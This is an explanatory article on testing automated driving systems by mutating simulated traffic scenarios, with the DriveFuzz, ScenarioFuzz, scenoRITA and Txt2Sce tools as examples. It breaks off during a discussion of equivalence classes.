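# Mutating simulated driving scenarios to test AI components: equivalent cases and unexpected situations

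## Simulated driving tests and the two meanings of mutation

Scenario mutation is a method for testing automated driving software. A tester changes one part of a simulated traffic situation, such as the position of an obstacle, the weather or the grip of the road, and runs the software again. The starting situation is called the seed scenario, the rule for making the change is a mutation operator, and the result is a mutated scenario. Some changes should leave the correct behaviour the same, so one seed can produce a set of equivalent tests. Others create situations missing from the specification or the software's training data.

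Testers use simulation largely because road testing is slow and dangerous. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that a system would have to drive more than 11 billion miles to show, with 95% confidence, that it is 20% safer than an average human driver. Testers also cannot safely have real pedestrians walk in front of a prototype repeatedly.

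In the running example, the ego vehicle (the simulated car that the software controls) is travelling at 50 km/h on a dry urban road in daylight when that pedestrian steps out 25 m ahead. At 13.9 m per second, the car would reach the pedestrian's line in 1.8 seconds without braking. A hard stop on dry asphalt, at just under 8 m/s², takes about 12 m. That leaves about 13 m, or 0.9 seconds, for the software to detect the pedestrian and get the brakes working. A competent system can narrowly avoid the collision, so small changes to the scenario may well alter the outcome.

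### One run, from scenario file to verdict

A simulated test run starts from a file that describes the road, the surroundings, the weather, the other road users and the ego vehicle's task. In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021), for example, each scenario is a list of 32 values, one per attribute, and constraints rule out combinations that make no sense, such as a speed above 20 km/h on a steep curve. The simulator reads the values and builds the scene.

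The simulator then runs in a loop. It computes the data the car's sensors would produce at that instant, such as a camera image. The driving system, which is all the software under test that perceives, plans and steers, takes in this data and returns commands for steering, throttle and brakes. A physics model moves the car accordingly, the pedestrian advances a few centimetres, and the simulator renders the next image from the new positions. At 20 steps a second, the loop repeats 200 times in ten seconds of driving.

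An oracle, the rule that determines whether a run passed or failed, then checks the record. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025), the record is a sequence of states of the ego vehicle, each paired with the states of the objects around it. The oracle evaluates each property under test separately, so one run of the pedestrian scenario might pass on "no collision" and fail on "stays in its lane".

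### Modular and end-to-end driving systems

A modular driving system uses a separate program for each stage of driving. In the usual chain, as Zhong and colleagues describe it, localisation works out where the car is, perception finds obstacles and traffic signs, prediction estimates where the obstacles will go, planning computes a short trajectory, and control turns the trajectory into commands. Some of these stages are AI components, meaning they learned their behaviour from data. In the pedestrian scenario, the detector outputs a box labelled "pedestrian", the predictor extends the pedestrian's path into the lane, and the planner brakes. If the car still hits the pedestrian, an engineer can search the intermediate outputs for the first error.

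An end-to-end driving system learns the whole mapping from sensor data to driving. Early versions turned a camera image directly into a steering angle. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, note that the term has since widened. Many current systems keep recognisable internal stages but count as end-to-end because training couples those stages to the final driving plan. UniAD, one of the designs they survey, has stages for detection, tracking, mapping and prediction, all organised around planning. A tester can treat such a network as one large AI component, though it may still be possible to inspect its internal outputs.

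Testers can also examine an AI component by itself, for instance by giving a detector altered images and checking whether its outputs stay consistent. This scales well, but as Zhong and colleagues note, it misses the interactions among components. If a detector loses a pedestrian for two frames, the harm may depend on whether other components compensate or the planner releases the brake in the meantime.

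### Closed-loop runs and recorded images

The run described above is a closed-loop simulation because the system's actions change what it senses next. An open-loop, or offline, test takes fewer resources. It feeds the system recorded images and compares each output with what the human driver did. The outputs don't affect later images, so even if a network steers far too much to the left, the next frame still shows the road from where the human drove.

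Offline tests, which run a steering network on recorded images, miss the build-up of errors. In a closed loop, a small steering error moves the car slightly towards the kerb, the next image comes from a slightly wrong position, and the error can grow. Ul Haq and colleagues compared the two kinds of test on three steering networks from a public challenge by the online school Udacity, using more than 700 scenarios and around 350 hours of simulation. Every large prediction error in the offline tests led to a severe safety violation in the closed loop, but many closed-loop violations occurred without any large offline error. The team also looked for conditions under which offline tests could replace closed-loop ones, and found none where the two agreed with a probability above 71%. For steering networks of this kind, a failure on recorded images is therefore worth taking seriously, but a pass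 is weak evidence that the network will drive safely.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found no significant rank correlation between a complete planner's distance from the recorded path and its closed-loop score (ρ = −0.36). That comparison covered only seven planners, so it could easily have missed a moderate link. A newer open-loop score, which accounts for collisions, leaving the drivable area and progress along the route, correlated much more strongly with the closed-loop score (ρ = 0.90 across eight planners). How well an open-loop test predicts closed-loop driving therefore depends a good deal on what it measures. Even so, the survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats such scores as auxiliary, since a test on fixed recordings cannot measure accumulating errors, interaction or recovery.

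Some simulations are only partly closed-loop. In *DriveE2E* (2025), the simulator generates what the ego vehicle senses, while the other road users replay recorded paths. The pedestrian scenario works similarly if the pedestrian follows a fixed script. The ego vehicle's motion affects what it senses next, but the pedestrian will not jump back if the vehicle fails to brake.

### Functional, logical and concrete scenarios

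A scenario can be a short description, such as "a pedestrian steps out in front of a car", or a file with every number filled in. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) distinguishes three levels of detail. A functional scenario is a description in words. A logical scenario replaces the words with parameter ranges and may include probabilities and conditions that link the parameters. A concrete scenario has one value for each parameter.

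| Level | The pedestrian example |
|---|---|
| Functional | A car drives along an urban road in daylight and a pedestrian steps out ahead of it. |
| Logical | Car's speed 30–60 km/h; distance to the pedestrian 10–60 m; walking speed 0.5–2.5 m/s; road friction coefficient 0.2–0.9 |
| Concrete | 50 km/h; 25 m; 1.4 m/s; 0.8 |

Only concrete scenarios can run in a simulator, and a logical scenario with continuous ranges contains infinitely many of them. Going down a level means turning words into numbers. In Menzel and colleagues' example, a car follows a truck round a motorway bend, and "follows" becomes the condition that the truck's position along the lane is greater than the car's.

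The levels have been used outside research. According to *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025), a car manufacturer specified logical scenarios for an automated lane-keeping system based on a UN regulation. The same paper distinguishes concrete scenarios that fix whole trajectories from those that fix only attributes. The pedestrian seed must fix only attributes, at least for the ego vehicle, because the test is meant to reveal that vehicle's trajectory.

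### The operational design domain and the oracle problem

A driving system's operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds and traffic that its developer designed it to handle. A domain of urban streets in daylight, dry or wet, at up to 60 km/h, covers the pedestrian seed. It also covers a mutated scenario with rain, but not one with deep snow, so a crash in the snow does not show that the system fails within its domain.

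The boundary of a domain is less clear than the definition suggests. Li and colleagues define normal operation by the domain and further assumptions, including sound tyres and brakes, clear road markings and other road users who obey the traffic rules. Read strictly, these assumptions exclude a pedestrian who steps into the road away from a crossing, although city drivers meet such pedestrians every day. A tester therefore needs to know which assumptions the developer wrote down.

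A scenario inside the domain can be made into a test case. Menzel and colleagues explain that a concrete scenario becomes a test case once the expected behaviour is specified. The functional-safety standard ISO 26262 also calls for the acceptable variations to be stated. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) takes a similar definition from another standard, ISO/PAS 21448, in which a test case is a scenario plus pass/fail criteria.

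Those criteria are hard to write. A collision is clearly a failure, but experienced drivers would disagree about some other outcomes, such as stopping 2 m short of the pedestrian, stopping 12 m short, or steering around them through an empty oncoming lane. The difficulty of deciding whether an output is right is known as the oracle problem. In *DeepTest*, Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) consider a full manual specification infeasible for a learned driving system, because writing one would amount to recreating a human driver's logic.

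In practice, test oracles avoid this problem by using measurable criteria. Moghadam, Borg and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Testing in an ADAS Case Study*, count a failure when more than a set share of the car's outline leaves the lane. Bench2Drive, the closed-loop benchmark in the study by Wang and colleagues, gives a score instead of a pass or fail. It multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction, 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.70 for running a red light. A car that hits one pedestrian but finishes the route with no other infractions scores 50 out of 100, so the score is reasonable for ranking planners but a strange basis for deciding whether one passes. Another approach compares the system's behaviour before and after a mutation, using a metamorphic relation, a statement of how the behaviour should change or stay the same.

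### Mutating programs and mutating scenarios

In software engineering, "mutation testing" has usually meant mutating the program rather than the test scenario. This technique, which dates from the 1970s, plants small faults in a program, for example by changing an "and" to an "or", and reruns the existing tests. The share of faulty versions that make at least one test fail measures how well the tests detect faults. In a driving system, a planted fault might delay the planner's braking condition by half a second. If the pedestrian test still passes, it is too weak to detect that fault.

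Scenario mutation creates new tests by changing the situation around the software while leaving the software itself unchanged. A failure in one of these tests suggests a fault in the driving system or in the new test.

The two kinds of mutation also differ in whether equivalence is useful. In program mutation, an equivalent mutant is an altered program that behaves exactly like the original. No test can detect it, and testers spend effort removing such mutants. In scenario mutation, testers often want equivalent scenarios, because the expected behaviour carries over from the seed.

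Evolutionary search uses "mutation" in a related sense, for scenario mutation guided by a score. Moghadam and colleagues use this kind of search to generate test roads for a lane-keeping system in the simulator BeamNG. Their search favours roads on which the car strays far from the middle of the lane, recombines them, and then makes small random changes, a step called mutation.

### From altered images to executable scenarios

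The idea of making tests by damaging good inputs comes from fuzzing, in which a tool alters files or messages, often at random, and checks whether the program crashes. This works badly for driving networks because random noise seldom looks like anything on a road, and a wrong steering angle does not crash the program.

*DeepTest*, which appeared at a software engineering conference in 2018, met both difficulties. Tian and colleagues started from recorded road images and applied nine kinds of change, including brightness, blur, rotation, rain and fog. They then checked the steering angles of three networks from the Udacity challenge. A network could deviate from the human driver's angle on an altered image, within a limit set by its own ordinary error:

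$$(\hat{\theta}_i - \theta_{ti})^2 \le \lambda \cdot MSE_{orig}$$

Here θ̂ᵢ is the human's angle for image i, θₜᵢ is the network's angle for the altered version, MSE_orig is the network's mean squared error on the unaltered images, and λ sets the tolerance. With λ at 5, the tool reported 6,339 erroneous behaviours. The researchers checked these by hand and judged 130 to be false alarms. The total needs careful interpretation because one network in fog accounts for 4,112 of the cases, and the count for rain falls from 6,133 to 63 as λ rises from 1 to 10.

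In *DeepRoad*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) objected that the rain in *DeepTest* was a set of lines drawn over a photograph and the fog a dimmed picture mixed with smoke. With such images, nobody can tell whether an error comes from a flaw in the network or from the test. Zhang and colleagues turned to a generative adversarial network, a model that learns to produce images resembling a given collection. They trained it on YouTube footage of heavy snow and hard rain, then used it to repaint the Udacity recordings.

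At a tolerance of 10 degrees, the rainy versions produced 5,279 inconsistent steering angles in the network Autumn, 710 in Chauffeur and 656 in Rwightman. At 40 degrees, Rwightman's count fell to zero, while Autumn's stayed at 5,279. Autumn's steering angle therefore jumped by more than 40 degrees on every flagged frame, which suggests that the network failed completely on the repainted images. The experiment does not show whether real rain would have the same effect.

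Both projects altered images and measured steering on recordings, so neither could show whether a car would have left the road. Adding rain to a photograph also doesn't lengthen the braking distance. Executable scenarios removed these limits as detailed simulators became widely available. Zhong and colleagues collected 32 papers on this kind of testing, most from 2018 or later. When the tester changes the scenario description, the simulator rebuilds the scene, so a single edit can darken the sky, wet the asphalt and lower its grip. The ego vehicle then has to stop for the pedestrian under those conditions.

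## What mutation operators change in a scenario

A mutation operator changes some fields of the scenario description, such as the walking speed in the pedestrian seed, within stated limits and copies the rest. Written as a function, an operator m takes a scenario s and parameters θ, which fix what to change and by how much:

$$m(s,\theta)=\begin{cases}s' & \text{if } pre(s,\theta) \text{ and } valid(s')\\ \bot & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

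Here s′ is the edited scenario, *pre* is the precondition (what the original scenario must contain for the edit to make sense), and *valid* checks the result. The symbol ⊥ means the operator returns no scenario.

Suppose an operator moves a pedestrian along the kerb. Its parameters might be "this pedestrian" and "3 m towards the car". The precondition is that the scenario contains a pedestrian, and the validity check is that the new position doesn't overlap a lamp post or a parked car. If both hold, the pedestrian steps out at 22 m instead of 25 m and everything else stays the same. A cut-in operator, which makes another vehicle swerve into the ego vehicle's lane, requires a vehicle in the next lane. The pedestrian seed has no such vehicle, so the tester would have to add one first.

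Tools choose parameter values in several ways. *Txt2Sce* (Ji, Feng and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool of the same name that turns written accident reports into test scenarios and then mutates those scenarios. The tool draws some values at random from a range and adds normally distributed noise to others, such as vehicle length. It tries every option in short lists, such as traffic-light colours, and computes some positions from the map. *Dance of the ADS* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents ScenarioFuzz, which draws values from the full range in its first round and afterwards stays within five steps of the current value.

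Step size matters because some failures occur only within a very small range of values. In *Driving Quality-Guided Fuzzing*, Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2022) tested driving systems with a tool called DriveFuzz. In one case, a car turning at a junction hit a stationary obstacle only when the obstacle was between 14.60 and 15.26 m from the car's starting point. An operator that moves obstacles a metre at a time could easily skip that 66 cm range.

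The seeds differ widely in how much traffic they contain. Each DriveFuzz seed has a map, a start and a destination, with sunny weather and no other road users. Kim and colleagues prepared 40 of them, covering city streets, highways, interchanges, intersections and roundabouts, and kept a seed only if the system under test completed the drive without a fault. In principle, any later failure therefore comes from something the operators added. Txt2Sce's seeds already contain the traffic that preceded a real accident.

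### Objects

Object operators add, remove, replace or move other road users and obstacles, or change their routes and speeds. DriveFuzz creates a vehicle or pedestrian within a set distance of the ego vehicle's starting point and assigns it one of four behaviours: obeying the traffic rules, performing a sequence of manoeuvres such as lane changes, heading straight for its destination regardless of obstacles, or standing still. Later mutations can change its starting point, destination, speed and path, but not its type or behaviour.

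Some tools allow much faster traffic than others. *SCENORITA* (Almanee, Wu and colleagues, 2021) takes its ranges from US transport authorities and published walking and running speeds.

| Tool | Pedestrians | Other vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| DriveFuzz | Up to about 10 km/h | Up to about 32 km/h |
| ScenarioFuzz | 3.6–14.4 km/h | 10.8–36 km/h |
| scenoRITA | 4.5–10.5 km/h | 8–110 km/h |

DriveFuzz's seeds include highways, but with this cap the ego vehicle never meets another car at highway speed.

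How a tool stores an object also limits what the tool can change. scenoRITA, by Almanee and colleagues, describes each obstacle with ten separate values: identity number, start, end, heading, length, width, height, speed, type, and whether it moves. Earlier tools that combined two scenarios swapped whole obstacles, so a cyclist kept its route and speed in the new scenario. scenoRITA can combine one obstacle's starting point with another's speed.

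On Apollo, a modular driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, scenoRITA found 1,026 distinct safety and comfort violations. A version that swapped whole obstacles between scenarios, without mixing their attributes, found 831, and random generation found 826. Mixing attributes therefore exposed about 23% more violations than swapping whole obstacles, which did hardly better than random generation.

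Choosing edits at random wastes many of them on vehicles that never come near the ego vehicle. *SimADFuzz* (Yang, Zhou and Chen, 2024) deals with this by checking the distances recorded in the previous run. It replaces any vehicle that covered less than 10 m or steadily moved away from the ego vehicle. It also creates pedestrians within 20 m of the ego vehicle, since those much further away are unlikely to cross its path.

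In three hours of testing InterFuser, a learned driving system that combines data from several sensors, SimADFuzz found 24 distinct violations, compared with 14 for a version with random selection and mutation. The full tool also uses a trained model to choose which scenarios to develop further, so the replacement rule accounts for only part of the gain.

Changes to objects mostly exercise sensing, perception and planning. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Pham, Yang and Yang, 2024) concentrates on perception. Its tool, SimsV, mutates pedestrians, vehicles, and their positions and paths, then compares the objects in the simulator with those Apollo 7.0 detected. Since the whole system keeps driving, the tester can also see whether a missed object leads to a collision.

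Size and colour can matter as much as position. A tester who only moved a standard adult in dark clothes around the map would not have found two problems that Wang and colleagues found with ScenarioFuzz. In Autoware, an open-source modular driving system, the lidar stage, which measures distances with laser pulses, missed children and people lying on the ground. Transfuser, an end-to-end system, failed to detect red objects.

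### Weather and light

DriveFuzz and ScenarioFuzz both run in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and vary eight weather fields: rain, cloud, wind, fog, wetness, standing water, and the sun's direction and height. SimADFuzz, which also runs in CARLA, samples rain intensity from 0 to 100 and the sun's height from −90° (deepest night) to 90° (directly overhead). Unlike an added obstacle, which may block the ego vehicle's path, these changes leave it clear.

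A weather operator should mainly make it harder to see. Kim and colleagues list weather as affecting sensing and perception, and use a separate operator for grip. Their design gives no reason to expect heavier rain in CARLA to make the road slippery. A tester can check whether rain affects grip in a particular simulator by braking from 50 km/h once in sunshine and once in rain, with everything else fixed, and comparing the stopping distances.

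In Txt2Sce, changing the weather also changes the friction. Ji and colleagues draw a friction coefficient of 0.2–0.5 for rain and 0.5–0.8 for fog. The visibility value is 100–500 in rain and 50–100 in fog. This is more realistic than rain that doesn't affect the road's grip, but it makes a failure harder to explain. If the car hits the pedestrian in the rain, the detector may have reacted late, or the car may have had too little grip to brake in time.

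Two more runs help separate these explanations. The first combines rain with the dry road's friction, and the second combines a clear sky with the wet road's friction. If only the first ends in a collision, the cause is the rain's effect on perception. If neither does, the failure requires both changes, perhaps because rain delays detection by half a second and the car can still stop in time on a dry road but not on a wet one.

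Drawing each weather field separately can produce unrealistic combinations, such as a downpour from a cloudless sky. Txt2Sce also draws the sun's elevation from −180° to 180°, although the sun is never more than 90° above or below the horizon. Values outside −90° to 90° only repeat positions that the tool can already reach with a different compass direction.

Weather also has no effect on a system that doesn't use cameras or other sensors. For example, fog can't hide a pedestrian from CARLA's Behavior Agent, one of the two systems that Kim and colleagues tested. Wang and colleagues explain that this agent consists of planning and control and reads the state of the world directly from the simulator. NEAT, an end-to-end system in the ScenarioFuzz tests, does depend on its sensors, and its prediction of the scene from above became much worse at night.

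### Road surface

Friction determines how quickly a car can stop. On a level road, a car that brakes as hard as its tyres allow needs a distance of

$$d=\frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

where v is its speed, μ the friction coefficient and g the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². At 50 km/h, the pedestrian seed's coefficient of 0.8 gives about 12 m. A coefficient of 0.5 gives 20 m, and 0.3 gives 33 m.

If the friction coefficient is below about 0.39, the car cannot stop within 25 m even if it brakes the instant the pedestrian appears. Txt2Sce's range for rain is 0.2–0.5, so if the simulator's friction works as in this formula, the car cannot stop in time from 50 km/h in almost two thirds of random draws. A system that had already slowed to 40 km/h because of the rain would need only 21 m at a coefficient of 0.3. The mutated scenario can therefore test whether the system adapts its speed to the weather,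 if the run starts early enough for it to do so.

DriveFuzz lowers friction only in patches, which Kim and colleagues call puddles. Each puddle has a location, a size and a friction value. Puddles are invisible, like black ice, so the ego vehicle has no visual reason to slow down beforehand, and the test mainly measures how it recovers once its wheels slip. Kim and colleagues list the affected parts as planning and actuation (the stage that turns a plan into steering, throttle and brake commands).

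One puddle test exposed a fault in Behavior Agent. The wheels slipped and the car failed to reach its target speed, so the controller kept increasing the torque. When the car left the puddle, the tyres suddenly gripped and it shot forwards out of control. Production cars usually have electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels and limits engine power in such a situation, but Behavior Agent has nothing equivalent. Changing only the rain or traffic would not have exposed this fault, because it occurs when grip suddenly returns.

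ScenarioFuzz also varies the number, position, size and friction of such patches. SimADFuzz has no road-surface fields.

### Traffic events

Traffic-event operators change what happens during the run and when. They can turn a signal red, make a car brake suddenly or cut in, or have a cyclist set off just as the ego vehicle arrives. These operators edit the fields for signal states, the order of actions, the conditions that start them, and how abruptly they happen.

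In Txt2Sce, a road user's behaviour is a sequence of actions drawn from 13 basic types, such as turning, accelerating and slowing down. Ji and colleagues change an action's target speed to as much as 1.5 times its original value for an acceleration, or as little as half for a deceleration. They also vary the shape of the speed change and the limits on acceleration and top speed. A car may therefore slow to the same speed in two scenarios, but gradually in one and almost instantly in the other. The tool also sets traffic lights to green, yellow or red.

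Kim and colleagues describe an older tool, AV-Fuzzer, that divides a run into five time slices and gives two other cars a target speed and a manoeuvre in each. Changing one car's manoeuvre in one slice from "go straight" to "change to the left lane" can produce a cut-in. The same edit one slice later may have no effect because the ego vehicle has already passed.

Cut-ins test prediction and planning as well as detection, so they can expose failures that a test of the detector alone would miss. In DriveFuzz's runs, Autoware's lidar picked up a car cutting in and its perception stage correctly identified it as a vehicle, but the local planner ignored it and never commanded a stop.

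Changing traffic lights is useful only if the system under test can recognise them. Otherwise, it produces many failures with a single cause. Wang and colleagues report that Autoware did not recognise any traffic lights in CARLA. In their six-hour comparison on a straight road, red-light violations made up 28 of the 60 error scenarios produced by AV-Fuzzer and 19 of the 33 produced by ScenarioFuzz.

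### The four families applied to the pedestrian seed

The table shows what one operator from each family changes in the original seed. Distances are measured from the car's position when the pedestrian steps out, and fields not shown stay the same.

| Operator | Field | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object: replace the walking adult with a running child | Height | 1.75 m | 1.10 m |
| | Speed | 1.4 m/s | 2.5 m/s |
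| Weather and light: add heavy rain and lower the sun | Rain, from 0 to 100 | 0 | 80 |
| | Sun's height | 45° | 10° |
| Road surface: add a slippery patch | Friction between 10 and 20 m ahead | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Traffic event: make the pedestrian stop | Action after stepping out | Walks across | Stops mid-lane for 3 s |

The running child is easier for the car to avoid than the adult, though it may be a harder test for a detector. An unbraked car arrives after 1.8 seconds, when the adult is 2.5 m into the 3.5 m lane and directly in its way. The child has run 4.5 m by then and has already left the lane. To keep the conflict, the tester would also have to delay the child's start or move the child further from the lane, so one meaningful change requires edits to several fields.

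This operator adds rain but does not change friction, so the stopping distance remains 12 m. Any new collision must result from slower or poorer perception, which can use up the 0.9 seconds available in the seed scenario.

The slippery patch tests almost the opposite, since the view is perfect. Suppose the system needs half a second before the brakes take effect. On the seed's dry road, the car stops about 6 m short of the pedestrian's line. With the patch, it is still moving at about 10 km/h when it reaches that line. If the patch were 6 m long instead of 10 m, the car would stop about 2 m short, so the patch's length matters as well as its friction.

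When the pedestrian stops in the lane, perception and grip are as good as before. The change mainly affects a system that predicts the pedestrian will keep walking and brakes only lightly to let them clear the lane. It has to correct its prediction and brake harder, with less road left.

### How the tools combine operators

Real accidents often involve several of these conditions at once, and most tools stack their operators. They cover the four families unevenly.

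| Tool | Objects | Weather and light | Road surface | Traffic events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveFuzz | Vehicles and pedestrians | Eight fields | Invisible patches | Sequences of manoeuvres |
| ScenarioFuzz | Vehicles and pedestrians, including appearance | Eight fields | Patches | Speed and turns along a path |
| SimADFuzz | Vehicle and pedestrian routes | Fields including rain, fog and sun height | None | No separate fields |
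| Txt2Sce | Type, size, position and added obstacles | Weather type, visibility and sun | Friction changes with weather | Signals, speeds and actions |

SimsV, by Pham and colleagues, has a narrower focus and mainly changes obstacles to test perception. The scenario language Scenic takes a simpler approach. Its *mutate* command adds normally distributed noise to the positions and headings of chosen objects. This is useful for making close variants of one scene, but it doesn't turn a pedestrian into a cyclist or make a car brake.

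Ji and colleagues sort Txt2Sce's mutation operators into four families of their own: dynamics (speeds and accelerations), trajectories, physical attributes, and environment, which includes weather, signals and inserted obstacles. The tool first splits a seed scenario into a fixed template and a list of blocks, such as the weather, one vehicle or one action. It mutates each block, then puts the scenario back together one block at a time, always in the order weather, road users, signals, events, obstacles.

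The result is a tree in which each scenario contains one block more than its parent. If block bᵢ has M(bᵢ) mutated versions, the number of scenarios is

$$M(b_1)+M(b_1)M(b_2)+\dots+\prod_{i=1}^{n}M(b_i)$$

With two versions of each of five blocks, this comes to 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 scenarios. Ten blocks would give 2,046. The tool therefore groups scenarios with a similar structure and keeps a random half of each group.

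The tree helps testers diagnose crashes. If the car stops safely in a parent scenario but crashes after the tool adds an oncoming van, the van or its interaction with the earlier blocks probably triggered the crash. DriveFuzz also adds one road user or puddle at a time, but it mutates each new component several times and carries forward the version in which the car drove worst. This gives the tester a more difficult scenario after each round, but not the systematic set of sibling scenarios needed to compare one block's effects under many conditions.

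### Rejecting and repairing invalid scenarios

Random edits easily produce scenarios that make no physical sense. Two cars may overlap, a pedestrian may start inside a wall, or a vehicle may have a destination it cannot reach by road. A simulator may run some of these scenarios anyway, and the tester then learns nothing about the driving system from the resulting collision.

The easiest defence against an invalid edit is to reject it and try another. DriveFuzz checks that road users start at least a few metres apart and don't overlap buildings or traffic lights, and it draws a new position if a check fails. Kim and colleagues report an average of 300 retries and an extreme case of 2,000, but these took little time compared with the simulation itself, which used 94% of the total. DriveFuzz also loads every object before the run begins, so none can materialise in front of the car.

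Some validity rules also exclude useful tests. DriveFuzz cannot generate a pedestrian who waits at the kerb until the car is close and then jumps out, because Kim and colleagues wanted to avoid collisions that were not the system's fault. Yet the pedestrian seed is close to this case, and a good system can stop in time on a dry road. A rule based on the distance left for stopping would reject only the versions in which no system could stop in time.

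Repair keeps the edit but changes other fields so that the scenario is valid. In scenoRITA, an obstacle's type sets the allowed range for its speed and size. If a mutation turns a car travelling at 60 km/h into a pedestrian, the speed must drop to between 4.5 and 10.5 km/h and the dimensions must shrink. Combining the start of one route with the end of another can also leave a vehicle with no legal route, so scenoRITA checks for a path in the direction of traffic and draws new locations until it finds one. The repaired scenario may differ from its parent in more ways than the tester intended, which weakens any comparison between the two.

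A third approach is to let the operators choose only from valid locations. Wang and colleagues criticise DriveFuzz because its random placements put vehicles in unreasonable positions and give them unreachable destinations. ScenarioFuzz first collects positions and connected paths from the simulator's road map, then uses this collection to place road users. SimADFuzz keeps altered vehicle routes on the same stretch of road.

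Wang and colleagues measured the collection's contribution by testing six driving systems using DriveFuzz with and without it. On CARLA's Basic Agent, adding the collection raised the average number of runs with an error from 34 to 75 in the same testing time. But the total number of runs also rose, from 95 to 344, because each took 63 seconds instead of 233. The share of runs with an error therefore fell from 36% to 22%. This share fell on five of the six systems and rose only on Transfuser, from 57% to 64%. Most of the benefit seems to have come from shorter runs rather than from runs that were more likely to reveal an error.

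DriveFuzz deliberately allows odd but possible situations, such as a driver standing on a highway beside a broken-down car. A tool that places people only on mapped paths may never create that driver if the map has no path there.

Txt2Sce's seeds need a further check because a language model writes part of each one. The tool produces files in OpenSCENARIO, an industry standard for describing what happens in a driving scenario. A standard program checks that each seed has the correct format, but not whether it describes the right accident. Ji and colleagues compared the model's answers with the accident reports by hand. The model got the type of the other road users right in 97.6% of cases and their positions in 87.8%. The researchers corrected the errors before generating the seeds. All 33 seeds then ran in CARLA, but two still differed from the reports in the timing of another road user's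 actions.

### Faults found with DriveFuzz

In about a week of testing, DriveFuzz found 34 bugs, 33 of them previously unknown. Of the new bugs, 17 were in Autoware, 13 in Behavior Agent, and three in CARLA itself. By publication in 2022, developers had confirmed ten. The tested versions are now at least about four years old, so the results are a poor guide to Autoware today, but they are still useful evidence of the kinds of fault that scenario mutation can find.

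Many faults were ordinary programming errors in how the system handled a situation. At the bottom of a steep hill, Autoware's lidar detected the flat road ahead as an obstacle, and the car stopped permanently. Behavior Agent checked for obstacles only in its own lane, so it could hit a car on the road it was turning onto. In CARLA, the simulated car sometimes failed to carry out Autoware's steering commands and crashed into a building. Only a closer look at the recorded commands showed that Autoware was not at fault.

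Kim and colleagues also recorded which of their four mutation strategies exposed each bug. One strategy introduced aggressive manoeuvres, another lawful but dense traffic, a third reckless or stationary road users, and the fourth slippery patches. Of the 33 new bugs, 23 appeared under all four strategies. Some of these hardly depended on mutation. For example, Autoware planned an impossible path whenever its destination faced the wrong way in the lane.

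The other ten needed a particular kind of change, which for two of them was a slippery patch. Although the tool has eight weather fields, weather made no difference to any of the 11 bugs that involved another road user or object. Most of these faults lay in the planning logic, and one of the two systems didn't depend on cameras, so weather operators may still be useful for testing learned perception.

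ScenarioFuzz later found more bugs, 58 in six systems. But Wang and colleagues count any departure from expected performance or safety standards as a bug, so the two totals are not a fair comparison of the tools.

### Unexpected behaviour found with Txt2Sce

For Txt2Sce, Ji and colleagues collected 387 reports of accidents involving autonomous vehicles in California between 2019 and April 2024. They removed rear-end collisions and grouped similar reports, which left 33 seeds. Mutating these seeds produced 4,373 scenario files. The tool then filtered out similar files, and they ran the remaining 1,832, again testing Autoware.

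| Behaviour | Cases |
|---|---|
| Uneven or abrupt motion | 1,143 |
| Failure to reach the goal properly | 223 |
| Failure to start | 185 |
| Collision | 179 |
| Wrong response to a signal or obstacle | 58 |

Almost two thirds of the 1,788 cases in the 1,832 runs concern smoothness, so the total is less alarming than it may look. Ji and colleagues limit average jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, to 0.9 m/s³ over one second. An emergency stop for the pedestrian would exceed that limit many times over, even though it would be the right response. Collisions are more informative, and they occurred in about one run in ten.

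Adding road users made collisions more likely. Scenarios with two other road users produced 62.5% of the collisions, although they were only about half as common as scenarios with one, which implies a collision rate more than three times as high. Inserting a stationary obstacle increased Autoware's error rate by 36.9%, even though some of the obstacles did not block the path. Objects beside the road therefore appear to affect the planner too.

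The results for weather are harder to interpret. Rain or fog was present in 73.7% of the collisions, which Ji and colleagues attribute to poor visibility and slippery roads. The percentage supports that explanation only if rain and fog were clearly less common among all the runs. They may have been very common, because the tool mutates the weather block first. Txt2Sce also changes friction together with the weather, so the collision count cannot be used to separate the effects of poor visibility and slippery roads.

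Low grip more convincingly explains why, on some wet roads, Autoware kept issuing commands to drive but the car never moved. When Ji and colleagues reproduced the failure, they found that the controller was applying high throttle and a large steering angle at the same time, so the front wheels slipped. Other failures to start came from loading delays, not the road. In scenarios with more road users, the system took longer to load, and the destination sometimes arrived after the control programs had begun waiting for a path. The control programs could not recover, and the researchers had to fix the order in which Autoware's programs started before they could continue testing.

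## Equivalence classes drawn from the specification

Mutation operators can produce far more scenarios than anyone can run, so testers look for groups of scenarios similar enough that one or two can represent the rest. They usually start with the specification, which states the conditions the driving system must handle. Grouping scenarios by required behaviour or by the cause of a failure requires more information than these conditions.

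### Equivalence relations and equivalence partitioning

An equivalence relation is a rule for when two things count as the same for some purpose. If s ~ t means that scenarios s and t are equivalent, the relation must be:

- reflexive: s ~ s for every scenario
- symmetric: if s ~ t, then t ~ s
- transitive: if s ~ t and t ~ u, then s ~ u

Any relation with these properties divides the scenarios into equivalence classes, and each scenario belongs to exactly one class.

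Transitivity rules out some definitions of equivalence. Suppose a tester calls two versions of the pedestrian seed equivalent when the pedestrian's distance differs by at most 1 m. Then 25 m is equivalent to 24 m, 24 m to 23 m, and so on down to 10 m, so 25 m must be equivalent to 10 m. But the car needs about 12 m to stop on a dry road, so it can avoid a collision at 25 m and not at 10 m. A long series of small mutations can leave a class in the same way, even though no single step looks important.

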